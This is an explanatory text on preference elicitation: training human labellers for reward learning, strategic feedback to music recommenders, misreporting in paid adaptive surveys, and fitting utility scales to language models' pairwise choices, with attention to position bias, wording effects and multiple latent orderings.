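The researchers tried three interventions, each with one group for partial return, one for regret and a control group. In the first, they displayed the relevant totals next to each path without telling people to use them. Calculating these totals requires already knowing the reward function, so this intervention served only as a proof of concept. In the second, they taught people to calculate the totals, gave them feedback on practice comparisons, and told them to choose accordingly. In the third, they changed only the question. The control group was asked "Which path do you prefer?", while the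 other groups were asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

The table shows the percentage of answers that matched each model's prediction, first in the control group and then in the group steered towards that model.

| Intervention | People per group | Partial return | Regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Displaying the totals | 39–43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
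| Training | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, then a different game | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Rewording the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Training and displaying the totals both had large effects within the same game. Rewording had a smaller effect, and only for partial return. In a follow-up with random events, a question meant to favour a third model significantly shifted answers towards regret instead, so researchers can't assume a new wording will have the effect they intended.

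The training and rewording groups were very small, and the significance tests treated each person's roughly 50 answers as if they came from different people. The researchers also replaced participants who failed checks of understanding or attention. In the first training experiment, these checks removed 9 of 19 people from the control group and 9 of 19 from the partial return group, but only 1 of 11 from the regret group. Learning about regret may have helped people understand the game, but with such unequal exclusions, random assignment no longer guarantees comparable groups.

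### A better fit with a worse result

In most conditions, steering also helped the program learn a reward function that produced good driving. The exception was training people to use partial return. Their answers fitted the model much better than the control group's, but the program learned worse reward functions from those answers.

The cause was at least partly an identification problem. In 428 of the 500 comparisons, both paths had three moves. Adding 2 points to the value of every move adds 6 points to each path, so it changes none of the predicted choices. These comparisons therefore can't show whether a move loses or earns 1 point. If the trained van earns points for moving, it should keep driving and never reach the destination.

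Comparisons in which one path ends early can settle the question because the extra points no longer cancel out. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added 50 artificial answers about paths that reached the destination early, the program learned good reward functions more often. Training had made people's answers more consistent with the model, but it could not add information that was missing from the comparisons.

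### Clearer answers or different preferences?

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that their interventions change only how people express their values, not the values themselves. The question "Which path do you prefer?" is ambiguous because someone might reasonably judge either the points so far or the final result. Telling people which to judge could make their answers easier to interpret, much as asking for a weight in kilograms does.

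The experiment with a second game offers some support for this view. People learned the partial return rule in the delivery game and then applied it to a space game with different point values, where 86% of their answers matched the rule. Their answers still depended on what things were worth in the new game, so they had not simply memorised which paths to choose.

But the training also changed the question to one about which path had "the highest score so far" for people in the partial return group, and that has a correct answer whatever they think of the paths. When asked afterwards how often they agreed that the higher-scoring path was better, they averaged 4.2 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 6.3 for the corresponding question in the regret group. The control group's answers had fitted regret better than partial return, so the partial return training moved people away from how they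 seemed to judge paths naturally. If someone believes path B is better but follows the instructions and picks A, their recorded choice no longer reflects their own judgement.

This did little harm in the delivery game, where the points defined success and the program could calculate the value of a good position from them. It could do more harm when people have their own values. Suppose parents compare recordings of tutoring sessions and care mostly about what their child will remember next week. If researchers train them to judge only how well the child does by the end of the session, their answers may fit a model of immediate results almost perfectly. The answers would fit equally well if the parents didn't care about next week at all, so researchers could not identify from the data how much they care.

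Both readings predict a better fit, so finding one is poor evidence for either. A more useful test would randomly assign people to partial return or regret training and fit each group's answers with its own model. If training changes only how people express their values, both groups' answers should lead to the same reward function, as long as the comparisons are varied enough to identify it. In the delivery game, the researchers could also check the inferred reward function against the values they had taught.

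People's own values have no such answer key, and both kinds of training might leave out the same thing. As a further check, the parents could choose a real tutor some weeks later, with no mention of the rule they had learned. A group of untrained parents should be given the same choice. If the fitted reward function predicts the untrained parents' choices badly, the training has probably replaced parents' preferences in the data with something easier to model. If the trained parents also choose different tutors from the untrained parents, the training has changed more than how they answer.

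## Listeners who answer with later recommendations in mind

People can also try to steer the program that picks their menus. A listener may skip a song they like because playing it would bring too many similar ones. An analyst who takes the skip as dislike will get the listener's taste wrong.

Suppose a music service plays a cheesy pop song and follows it with one of two playlists. The listener would enjoy the song, so playing it is worth 1 more to them than skipping it. If they play it, the service will send a pop playlist worth 2 to them, and if they skip it, a mixed playlist worth 4. Playing the song is therefore worth 1 + 2 = 3 in total and skipping it is worth 0 + 4 = 4. In general, skipping a liked song pays when

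$$0 < u < W_{\text{skip}} - W_{\text{play}},$$

where $u$ is the immediate value of playing the song rather than skipping it, and each $W$ is what the listener expects the following playlist to be worth. The listener's tastes don't have to change with exposure for this to happen.

If the two playlists were equally good, the logit formula would give a 73% chance of playing the song. For a listener who looks ahead, the difference in value is 1 − 2 = −1, and the chance drops to 27%. The analyst infers that the listener dislikes the song, with a value of −1, when its actual value to the listener is 1.

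Listeners' answers now also depend on what they believe about the design rule, so keeping the complete record doesn't solve this problem as it did for adaptive surveys. A listener who values a song at 1 but expects playing it to reduce the value of later recommendations by 2 behaves exactly like one who values the song at −1 and never looks ahead. A researcher can tell them apart by changing what listeners believe about later recommendations while keeping the songs the same.

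### An experiment with a music player

For *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) recruited 750 people online and analysed 657, after excluding those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved very unusually. Each participant used a custom music player for two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart songs. The player picked popular songs at random from 16 genres, so participants' actions didn't affect its choices.

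The researchers told a randomly chosen half of the participants that an algorithm would learn their tastes and recommend songs to them at the end. They told the other half that the study was about what music people in general like. Before the second session, they told some participants that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to listening time. The rest got no such information.

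In the second session, people who expected recommendations gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes on average than those who didn't, an increase of nearly half. They also skipped 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds and spent roughly a fifth less time on each song. Cen and colleagues suggest that these listeners gave up some enjoyment to give the algorithm more feedback. People told that likes and dislikes counted more gave an average of 11.7 of them, compared with 6.4 among those told that listening time counted more.

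Because the researchers assigned the groups at random, the differences must come from what each group was told. But the main measure adds likes and dislikes together, so it can't show that anyone hid their taste. For example, a person who clicks "like" on more of the songs they enjoy gives the analyst better data.

The evidence that people hide their tastes comes from their answers to a survey question, after the experiment, about whether they ever tried to "talk" to their algorithm or "hide" things from it. One person sometimes withheld a thumbs-up from a song they liked, to avoid a feed full of similar artists. Another gave a thumbs-up during the experiment to a Blink-182 song they hated, because they wanted to hear similar bands. The first response understates how much the listener likes a song and the second overstates it, so an analyst can't correct for both by shifting every estimate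 in the same direction.

About 47% of participants described strategic behaviour on their own platforms, 28% described none, and 25% gave unclear answers. These figures are rough because ChatGPT classified the answers in ten sessions, and the share it classified as strategic had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points across them. The question also gave examples of strategic behaviour, which may have encouraged people to report it.

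### Were participants following hints?

Participants sometimes do what they think the researchers want, which psychologists call a demand effect. Someone who hears that likes matter may click "like" more often even if they don't care about later recommendations.

Cen and colleagues argue that demand effects can't explain their main results. Each participant saw only one description of the study's purpose, and it didn't explain how the algorithm worked. People who expected recommendations also made 6.9 more clicks on controls such as pause and rewind, which the instructions had not mentioned. This is a good argument, although people may also be more willing to help an algorithm when it is learning their own taste.

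Their other arguments are weaker. They point out that participants told about listening time gave fewer likes, although their instructions didn't mention likes. But if the algorithm gives more weight to listening time, a cooperative participant might reasonably conclude that likes matter less. The researchers also note that the promise of recommendations made younger people skip more, while older people mainly gave more likes and dislikes. But a hint could also affect age groups differently, and only the difference in skipping was statistically significant.

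If people were answering strategically, the information about the algorithm should have mattered most to those who expected recommendations, since the others had nothing to gain from using it. Cen and colleagues found no clear difference between the two groups. Their estimates are too imprecise to rule one out, but some of the information's effect probably came from people giving the kind of feedback they had been told would count. The effect of promising recommendations is therefore better evidence of strategic answering than the effect of the information.

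### Misreporting in paid surveys

Money can give survey respondents a similar reason to misreport. Economists often draw one of a subject's choices at random and carry it out, so that every choice could matter. Echenique and Prasad (2019) show in *Incentive Compatible Active Learning* that this can reward dishonesty when later questions depend on earlier answers.

Suppose a coin flip pays $8 or nothing, and a subject values it at $3. A halving search offers sure amounts in place of the flip, and the experimenter pays out one randomly drawn choice. An honest subject accepts $4, refuses $2 and accepts $3, so the draw pays $4, the flip or $3. A subject who pretends to value the flip at $5 refuses $4 and then accepts $6 and $5, so the draw pays the flip, $6 or $5, which is clearly better. Since the flip pays $4 on average, the analyst will conclude that this subject likes risk, when the subject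 dislikes it.

Analysts can sometimes infer true preferences from strategic answers. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) describes a model in which new users choose what to consume with later recommendations in mind, yet the platform can still tell their tastes apart. Echenique and Prasad prove a similar result for a survey that raises its offer step by step until the subject accepts. If the chance of paying the accepted offer falls steeply enough with each step, a subject whose true value is one of the offers will accept exactly one step above it, so the analyst can recover the true value by subtracting one step.

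An ordinary random draw may not meet this condition. Suppose the offers for the same coin flip rise from $1 to $8 in steps of $1, and the researcher draws one of the answered questions for payment. Under the power formula from the risk surveys, someone with $\rho = 0.5$ values the flip at $2 and someone with $\rho = 1$ values it at $4. Both do best by holding out for $8, so the analyst can't tell them apart. Making later offers less likely to be paid can make their answers differ, but it also weakens the incentive to answer carefully. With ten evenly spaced offers and a risk-neutral subject, the proof requires each accepted offer to be less than a twentieth as likely to be paid as the one before. The correction also assumes that everyone is strategic, so it would give the wrong value for an honest subject.

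### Fixing the paid question in advance

A more direct remedy is to choose the paid question before the survey starts. In *Prince* (Johnson, Baillon and colleagues, 2021), each subject first picks a sealed envelope that contains a complete choice, such as $4 or the coin flip. The subject's answers then serve as instructions for which option to hand over, so refusing $4 can no longer lead to an offer of $6. If the envelope offers $4, a subject who pretends to value the flip at $5 will get the flip instead of the $4 they prefer.

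The method takes more preparation, because researchers have to fill the envelopes before each session. They also have to anticipate which questions an adaptive survey might include, since subjects have no reason to think carefully about an amount they know can't be in the envelope. Because their adaptive experiment could lead to questions about very large sums, Johnson and colleagues told the 80 students that one possible outcome was over €3,000. They carried out the choices of only nine students.

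The survey may also end without settling the choice in the envelope, as happened with one of the nine envelopes. The subject then decides after opening it. The sealed envelope removes the financial reason to influence later questions, but the experiment doesn't show how much misreporting it prevented, because the comparison group for the adaptive questions made unpaid choices.

Echenique and Prasad offer another remedy, which doesn't need an envelope. The researcher lists the possible preferences and, for each one, finds the option that a person with that preference would like best. The subject compares each new option with the favorite so far, keeps the one they choose, and receives the final choice. A false answer can only discard an option the subject prefers. But if three features of a preference can each take ten values, there are 1,000 possible preferences and the survey needs 999 questions.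 Echenique and Prasad also found a much faster method for measuring people's beliefs about uncertain events, and it limits how much a subject can gain by lying.

A music service can't fix its later recommendations in advance without giving up personalisation. It could instead tell users that certain sessions won't affect their recommendations, and measure their tastes in those sessions. Some of Cen's participants already used private browsing to keep their activity from affecting recommendations. The method would work only if users believed the promise, and they might use such sessions mainly for music they don't usually want.

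### Paying people in adaptive product surveys

In *Crossing incentive alignment and adaptive designs in choice-based conjoint*, Sablotny-Wackershauser, Lichters and colleagues (2024) tested whether real rewards improve adaptive product surveys. They used the newer kind of adaptive interview, which starts with the person's ideal product and ends with choices between acceptable ones. They arranged these choices as a knockout tournament, and participants in the version with real rewards had a chance of receiving the winning product. The researchers told these participants that the stages were linked, so participants could have tried to influence which products appeared later.

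The table shows how often each survey predicted the product that participants chose in a separate task with real consequences. The pizza study had 278 participants and the food processor study had 422 in these four groups. The food processor figures are averages over three tasks.

| Survey | Pizza menus | Food processors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed questions, unpaid | – | 23% |
| Fixed questions, paid | 22% | 32% |
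| Adaptive questions, unpaid | 33% | 38% |
| Adaptive questions, paid | 49% | 46% |

Paying people improved the predictions of adaptive surveys, so the benefit of extra motivation probably outweighed the harm from any misreporting the payment caused. But the study didn't measure misreporting. Across four experiments, paid participants spent about 9% longer designing their ideal product, which could reflect either careful, honest answers or attempts to plan ahead.

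Estimates of how much people would pay for a food processor averaged €169 in the paid adaptive survey, €193 in the unpaid adaptive survey and €357 in the paid fixed survey. Misreporting to win a better prize can't explain most of the gap between adaptive and fixed surveys, because the gap was nearly as large when the adaptive survey didn't affect the prize.

An experiment with fitness trackers used a method closer to the sealed envelope. The researchers fixed a hidden list of nine products and used each winner's answers to estimate which one that person would like best. A false answer couldn't improve the list and might lead to a worse prize, although participants had to trust the estimate. The method raised the share of correct predictions from 36% in an unpaid adaptive survey to 45%, about the same gain as awarding the tournament winner as the prize in the food processor study. Researchers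 could test whether strategic answering affects such surveys by randomly assigning people to one of these two prize methods for the same products.

### When analysts can ignore strategic answering

Strategic answering is a concern only if subjects know that their answers affect later menus, and it is rarely safe to assume that users of recommenders don't know this. *Can Users Fix Algorithms* (2025) reports a survey of 100 users in which the vast majority believed that their behaviour affected their future recommendations, and a majority acted strategically for that reason. People taking a single survey may be less aware, but economists usually tell subjects how an experiment works.

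A fixed design doesn't guarantee honest answers either, because subjects' answers depend on whether they believe it adapts. Cen's listeners changed their behaviour even though the player picked songs at random. Asking them whether they had changed it would have been unreliable, since even participants who reported no change gave more likes and dislikes after hearing that these counted.

Subjects may also know that a survey adapts but be unable to work out how to benefit. Johnson and colleagues argue that methods such as DOSE, which Chapman and colleagues developed, are protected because the calculations behind each question are too complicated to exploit in practice. But subjects then can't see that honesty is their best option, and have to trust the researcher. They may also try to influence the questions and fail, which would still distort their answers. Simpler designs offer less protection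 because anyone who has seen a refusal lead to a lower price can guess that refusing might benefit them.

People who don't care about later menus have no reason to answer strategically. In the music experiment, the promise of recommendations led people who used services like Spotify more than once a week to give 4.7 more likes and dislikes, and everyone else to give 1.5 more. But the less frequent users still responded to the information about what the algorithm tracked, which again suggests that this information worked partly as an instruction.

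Researchers could test for strategic answering by telling a random half of the subjects that the next question is the last, letting the other half expect more questions, and showing everyone the same menu. Subjects who know the question is the last have no later menu to influence. If many subjects misreport to get better menus, the two halves should therefore answer differently, unless the misreports happen to cancel out.

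## Language models compared on pairs of outcomes in separate calls

When researchers put each question to a language model in a separate call, the model can answer it as if it were the first, because every call starts from the same trained model with no record of the other questions. Fatigue, earlier prices and earlier choices can't affect the answer, and the call contains no later menu for the answer to influence. Researchers can collect thousands of such answers from a model, whereas a comics reader can give only one rating unaffected by earlier strips.

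With separate calls, the answer $d_t$ doesn't depend on the history $H_t$, as long as the developer doesn't change the model during the experiment. It still depends on the format $f_t$, which includes the question's wording, the order of the outcomes and their labels, so its probability is $P(d_t \mid X_t, f_t, \theta)$. A researcher can therefore mistake the effect of a prompt for a preference even when nothing carries over between questions.

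### Where a model's random errors come from

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each token, the model computes a score $u_i$ for every token $i$ it could write next, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{u_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/\tau}}.$$

The researcher chooses the temperature $\tau$. Buchanan and Foster (2026) point out in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that this sampling rule is exactly the logit model of choice, with the scores as values and the temperature as the size of the random errors. If A's score is 0.5 higher than B's and the model must answer with one of the two, it picks A 62% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 73% at 0.5. As the temperature approaches 0, it always picks A. When a model's weights are public, researchers can read the scores from a single call instead of estimating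 them from repeated choices.

The match holds for any scores, so it doesn't show that a model has stable preferences. Stable preferences would require the difference in score between two options to stay the same across prompts.

### Building a utility scale

*Utility Engineering* applies the random-utility approach to 23 language models, all from 2024 or earlier. The researchers wrote 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. In each question, the model read two outcomes, labelled A and B, and had to say which it would prefer, answering only "A" or "B". In most experiments, the researchers asked each question ten times with the outcomes in each order and combined the answers.

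They then fitted a Thurstonian model, in which the utility of each outcome varies from question to question around an average $\mu$ with a standard deviation $\sigma$. If the errors are normal and independent, the probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\Big((\mu_x-\mu_y)\,\big/\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}\,\Big).$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The model picks $x$ 76% of the time when the averages are 0.5 apart and both standard deviations are 0.5, but only 64% of the time when both standard deviations are 1.

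Larger models gave more consistent answers. For the largest models, the estimated chance that preferences among three random outcomes formed a cycle ($x$ over $y$, $y$ over $z$, and $z$ over $x$) fell below 1%. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time, so the fitted utilities have some predictive value outside the A-or-B format.

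The utility scales also implied exchange rates between lives in different countries. The researchers fitted the curve $U(N) = a \ln N + b$ to the utility of $N$ lives in each country, then looked for the numbers of lives in different countries that had equal utility. For GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model in 2024, one life in Japan had about the same utility as ten in the United States.

Small errors have a large effect on rates like this. If $a$ is 1 for both countries, a rate of ten corresponds to a gap of 2.3 between their values of $b$, and a prompt that shifted the gap by 0.7 would halve or double the rate. An exchange rate is also by definition a point where the model is indifferent, and models are most sensitive to the format when they are close to indifferent.

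### Choosing the next pair

Asking about each of the 124,750 possible pairs twenty times would require about 2.5 million answers per model, so the researchers used an adaptive design. They started with random pairs in which every outcome appeared equally often. After fitting utilities to the answers, they looked for pairs with similar utilities whose outcomes had been compared few times, asked about a random selection of these, and refitted the scale with the new answers. The design therefore favours near-ties, much like utility balance in product surveys. *Utility Engineering* reports that this design produced more accurate scales than random pairs did with the same number of questions.

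The first pairs are random, later pairs depend only on recorded answers and further random draws, and the fit uses every answer. This meets the main conditions for ignoring how the pairs were chosen, so the selection rule drops out of the likelihood, provided the Thurstonian model is right.

As an optional last step, the analyst can take answers that the fitted scale predicts confidently enough, add them to the data as if the model had given them, and fit the scale again. This step is harder to justify because the predictions contain no new information, so they can make the scale look more certain than it is.

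Near-ties also reveal little about $\sigma$. When two outcomes have the same average utility, the formula gives 50% whatever their standard deviations are.

Jee and Shaw (2026), in *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, used a similar design to rank 200 films for each of eight models. They first compared every film about 15 times, then matched films of similar estimated strength, and finally concentrated on the boundaries between ranks, especially near the top. Each of the eight models picked critically acclaimed films with modest box-office success over commercial hits that critics had ignored in 66–88% of direct comparisons.

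Jee and Shaw acknowledge that films which do well early get more comparisons. They argue that these early results hardly affected the rankings, since five separate runs produced similar rankings, with average correlations between 0.83 and 0.93. This agreement shows that chance differences between runs mattered little, but it can't rule out a bias that the design rule produces in every run, such as the one Hauser and Toubia found in product surveys. The likelihood argument is a better defence, and a run with random pairs would test it directly.

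### Answers that follow the position

Some models sometimes pick whichever option comes first. GPT-4o answered "A" when choosing between $3,000 and a car, and still answered "A" when the researchers swapped the two. It consistently chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. *Utility Engineering* interprets "always A" as expressing indifference when the format doesn't allow a tie. Combining both orders turns such answers into a 50:50 split, which made the fitted scales better at predicting other choices.

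Buchanan and Foster's results partly support this interpretation. They had twelve models choose between investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and standard deviation. When the two portfolios were identical, so indifference was the only sensible attitude, GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet gave the same label almost every time. Llama 3.1 (8B), a small model from Meta, split its answers about 58 to 42.

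But a model can also follow the position when it has a real preference. Buchanan and Foster showed seven open-weight models the same pairs in both orders and counted how often a model picked the same position twice. This never happened when one portfolio had a higher return and a lower risk. It happened in 14% of pairs where the higher return came with more risk, and in 42% of pairs with equal estimated utility. They argue correctly that position bias has no economic consequence when the portfolios are identical, but it can also decide choices between different portfolios, as it did in the 14% of pairs where return and risk conflicted.

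Averaging the two orders can therefore hide a weak preference. Suppose a model values a car 0.5 more than $3,000 on the logit scale, and being listed first adds 3 to an option's value. The model picks the car 97% of the time when the car comes first and 8% when it comes second. The average is 52%, which looks close to indifference, but without the position effect the model would pick the car 62% of the time.

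Buchanan and Foster avoid this problem by averaging score differences instead of choice frequencies. The car's lead is 0.5 + 3 = 3.5 in one order and 0.5 − 3 = −2.5 in the other, and the average is 0.5. The method works best when researchers can read the scores. With ten answers per order, a model that picks the car 97% of the time will usually pick it all ten times, and the logit formula then gives an infinite difference.

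The correction also assumes that the advantage of coming first is the same in both orders of a menu, though it can vary between menus. For Qwen 3 (8B), Buchanan and Foster estimated this advantage at 0.30 with menus chosen for statistical precision and −0.97 with random menus. The estimated risk aversion was almost the same with both sets of menus, because averaging the two orders had already removed the position effect from each pair.

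The position effect grew in the four models that Buchanan and Foster allowed to explain their reasoning before answering. For Llama 3.1 (8B), listing an option first affected the choice roughly as much as adding 4 percentage points to its expected return without the explanation, and 14 with it.

Adaptive designs that look for near-ties collect many of their answers on pairs where position matters most. These designs can still be used, but correcting for position is more important than it would be with random pairs.

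### Rewording the question

Buchanan and Foster measured risk aversion with the formula $V = m - \beta(s^2 + m^2)$, where $m$ is a portfolio's expected return and $s$ its standard deviation, both in percentage points. A model with $\beta = 0$ chooses by expected return alone, and a model with a higher $\beta$ gives up more return to avoid risk. All twelve models were risk-averse, with estimates of $\beta$ between 0.003 and 0.011.

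They then repeated the experiment on the open-weight models with two other wordings. One was a compact list of the figures, and the other told the model to "select" a portfolio instead of "choose" one. The table shows $\beta$ multiplied by 1,000.

| Model | Original wording | Compact list | "Select" wording |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 3.3 | 3.9 | 2.1 |
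| Gemma 2 (9B) | 7.9 | 6.5 | 5.1 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 11.4 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 9.1 | 0.2 | 5.8 |

Most of these estimates have standard errors of 0.1 or less, but these understate the real uncertainty because they leave out variation between wordings. For example, Ministral was the most risk-averse of the seven open-weight models with the original wording but the fourth most risk-averse with the compact list.

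The wording would noticeably change some models' decisions. For example, one portfolio might have an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and another an expected return of 12% and a standard deviation of 30%. By these estimates, Gemma 2 would pick the riskier one 49% of the time with the original wording, 56% with the compact list and 68% with the "select" wording. The large changes in $\beta$ matter less for Llama 3.1 (8B), because its choices in this experiment were close to random.

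Adding a third, clearly worse portfolio also changed the odds between the original two, as in the example of the red and blue buses. Buchanan and Foster's index of how stable these odds are is 1 when they stay the same, and it ranged from 0.92 for Llama 3.1 (8B) to 0.12 for Gemma 4. An index of 0.12 corresponds to the odds changing by a factor of about 15. The formula still holds within each prompt, so the change in odds means that the model computes different scores for the same two portfolios once a third is on the list.

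The models did much better on the other tests. They always favoured a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk, and their choices shifted smoothly as the figures changed. In tests for cycles, Claude 4.5 Haiku chose consistently 86% of the time, and every other model did so at least 95% of the time. So the models' rankings of portfolios are more stable than the strength of their preferences.

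Buchanan and Foster checked their method on a known preference by training Llama 3.1 (8B) to choose according to $\beta = 0.0045$. They then estimated $\beta$ as 0.00456 from menus the model hadn't seen in training. This is good evidence that the method can find a preference of the assumed form, but it doesn't show that models have one without this training.

*Utility Engineering* found less sensitivity to wording. It measured the scales of GPT-4o and a smaller version of it in seven languages and with several phrasings, labels and typing styles, and each model's scales correlated highly across these variations. Placing unrelated software logs before the question also made little difference. But the paper's outcomes range from receiving $10 to an asteroid devastating the Earth, so two scales can correlate strongly because they agree about extremes like the asteroid, even if they disagree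 about many closer pairs.

The films are a harder test because they are more alike. Jee and Shaw asked four models which film they preferred, which they liked more, and which was closer to their taste. For each model, the average correlation between the rankings was 0.84–0.88, about as high as between runs with the same wording. But when the researchers asked which film the model would recommend to a general audience, the correlation with the other rankings fell to about 0.3. A different answer is reasonable because that question has a different meaning, but the result shows that a model's preference ranking can be a poor guide to what it will recommend.

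### One ordering or several

Inconsistent answers could also mean that a model switches between several consistent orderings. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this with seven open-weight models. In each of four tasks, the models compared every pair from a set of 50 items, judging which joke was funnier, whom a runaway car should hit, which city had more people, or which isotope had the longer half-life. Each pair appeared in both orders and with four prompts.

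If a model has a single ranking of the items and its errors are equally large for every item, a wider gap in value must make its choice at least as predictable. A model that usually picks $i$ over $j$ and $j$ over $k$ must then pick $i$ over $k$ at least as often as it makes either of those choices. In nearly every case, the models broke this rule more often than chance would explain, even when the researchers looked at one prompt and one option order at a time. Differences in wording and position therefore can't fully explain the violations.

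Choices based on a single ordering can still break the rule if some items have larger errors than others, which the Thurstonian model in *Utility Engineering* allows. For example, suppose $i$, $j$ and $k$ have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, with standard deviations of 3, 0.1 and 0.1. A language model with these utilities would pick $j$ over $k$ almost every time but $i$ over $k$ only 75% of the time. Chawla and colleagues' main test therefore doesn't rule out the Thurstonian model.

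Cycles are stronger evidence against a Thurstonian scale with independent errors. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. Such a scale could produce this cycle only by chance in a limited sample.

Chawla and colleagues propose that each answer comes from one of several orderings. Ordering $k$ applies with probability $\pi_k$. The model then flips a fair coin with probability $\alpha_k$, and otherwise follows the logit formula with the values $v_{ik}$ for that ordering:

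$$P(i \succ j) = \sum_k \pi_k\left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2} + (1-\alpha_k)\frac{1}{1+e^{-(v_{ik}-v_{jk})}}\right].$$

The model with multiple orderings predicted answers about new pairs at least as well as a single ordering in most cases. In the moral dilemmas, the effective number of orderings, which gives less weight to rare ones, ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. Estimates near five are unreliable because the fit allowed at most five orderings and was less accurate in simulations with five.

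The orderings don't seem to explain all of the inconsistency. Gemma 4 needed only one ordering for the moral dilemmas, yet it broke the rule by a wider margin than GPT-OSS 20B, which needed nearly four. The fit also didn't account for prompts or positions, so some orderings may just reflect those.

A model can have several orderings without having several sets of values, because being unsure of a fact can produce the same pattern as having conflicting tastes. For example, DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver as the third-largest American city in two of its orderings for city size and 41st in the main one.

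Separate calls make the orderings harder to identify. An analyst could distinguish the two towns with different film rankings only by following individuals from one menu to the next. The analyst cannot follow an ordering across separate calls in this way, because the model may use a different one in each call. The estimated orderings therefore depend on the assumption that each ordering follows the logit formula. Asking two questions in the same call could show which preferences go together, but the first answer might influence the second.

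The film results look more orderly, with Jee and Shaw finding cycles in 4–13% of sets of three films, compared with 25% for coin flips and 16–20% for simulated choices from a single ordering with random errors. But they ran the models at a temperature of 0, which removes nearly all random error, and a single ordering without errors would produce no cycles. The cycles they found could come from the kind of inconsistency that Chawla and colleagues found, or from position effects among similar films, since each question presented its two films in random order.

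### Allowing "equal" and "depends"

Forced choices can make weak preferences look definite. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" when comparing 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy. The models gave one of these neutral answers in 48–100% of comparisons.

The researchers then checked whether the values a model stated matched its choices in 3,000 moral dilemmas. When the models had to choose in both tasks, the match varied widely between models. It improved when they could answer neutrally about the values but not in the dilemmas. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, the correlation between the rankings from the two tasks rose from about 0.2 to 0.7. When the models could answer neutrally in both tasks, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them.

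The improvement suggests that the forced answers to the dilemmas contained real information, since they agreed with preferences the models had volunteered. The later collapse doesn't show that this information was false. Mahajan and colleagues left neutral answers out of both rankings, so some rankings were based on few choices. A value that won three comparisons and got "depends" in the other twelve would have a 100% win rate and rank above one that won ten out of fifteen.

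The two neutral answers also mean different things. "Equal" suggests indifference, while a model with firm preferences can answer "depends" because the question gives too little detail about the situation. Treating both as a 50:50 choice would lose that distinction.

Finally, the researchers showed each model its own stated ranking of values before presenting the dilemmas. This didn't reliably bring the model's choices closer to the ranking, and for Claude models it made the match worse. A model's abstract ranking of values may therefore have limited influence on its choices in particular cases.

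### What the utility scale describes

Researchers disagree about whether these scales describe a model, a model with a particular prompt, or only the result of forcing it to choose. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, raised the question for surveys that compare a model's answers with those of different cultures. They tested whether a model's similarity to a culture comes from the model or from the survey's design, whether it carries over to other issues, and whether prompts can reliably make a model represent a culture. They concluded that such surveys have significant limitations and need systematic robustness checks.

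Jee and Shaw cite this instability as a reason to test their own method. Their checks partly address it by showing that film rankings can survive repetition and small changes in wording. The checks don't show that the rankings apply to other tasks, and the question about recommendations suggests they may not.

*Utility Engineering* makes the stronger claim that large models have value systems of their own. Besides the correlations between wordings, it reports that a linear formula could predict the fitted utilities from the internal activity of larger models. This is evidence that these utilities reflect something inside the model. But the formula might be detecting how desirable people would find each outcome, which a model could represent without having any such preference itself.

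Whether a choice reflects a stable preference probably depends on how far apart the options are. When one option is clearly better, models choose it whether it comes first or second, and we can reasonably attribute the preference to the model. Choices between close options vary with the prompt, so reports should include the prompt wording with any value difference or exchange rate based on them. When comparing abstract values, many models mostly give neutral answers if they can, so a complete ranking depends heavily on forcing them to choose.

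### An average that matches neither prompt

Researchers often combine several prompts to reduce the influence of any one of them, but the resulting scale may not match the model's values under any of the prompts. For example, an imaginary model compares an art-house film, a classic and a blockbuster. The first two columns give its values under two questions, and the third gives the scale that fits its combined answers, with the blockbuster set to zero.

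| Film | "Which do you prefer?" | "Which would you recommend?" | Fitted to both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Art-house film | 3 | −1 | 0 |
| Classic | 2 | 2 | 0.45 |
| Blockbuster | −1 | 3 | 0 |

The model picks the classic over the art-house film 27% of the time under the first question and 95% of the time under the second. If half the calls use each question, it picks the classic 61% of the time overall. By symmetry, it also picks the classic over the blockbuster 61% of the time, and it picks the blockbuster over the art-house film 50% of the time.

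The logit formula fits these three percentages exactly, and there are no cycles. The classic ranks first on the scale, although it does not rank first under either question. The other two films are tied on the scale, although they differ by 4 points under each question. More answers would make the estimates more precise but would not reveal this mismatch.

The result also depends on how often the researcher uses each question. If three quarters of the calls ask what the model prefers, the art-house film beats the classic 56% of the time and the blockbuster 74%, so the art-house film ranks first. A researcher who averages over prompts therefore needs a reason for choosing those prompts and proportions, such as how often people use each prompt.

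The researcher knows which prompt went with each answer, so fitting a separate scale to each prompt's answers would reveal the difference. It is harder to detect when a model switches between orderings under the same prompt, because the record doesn't show which ordering produced each answer.

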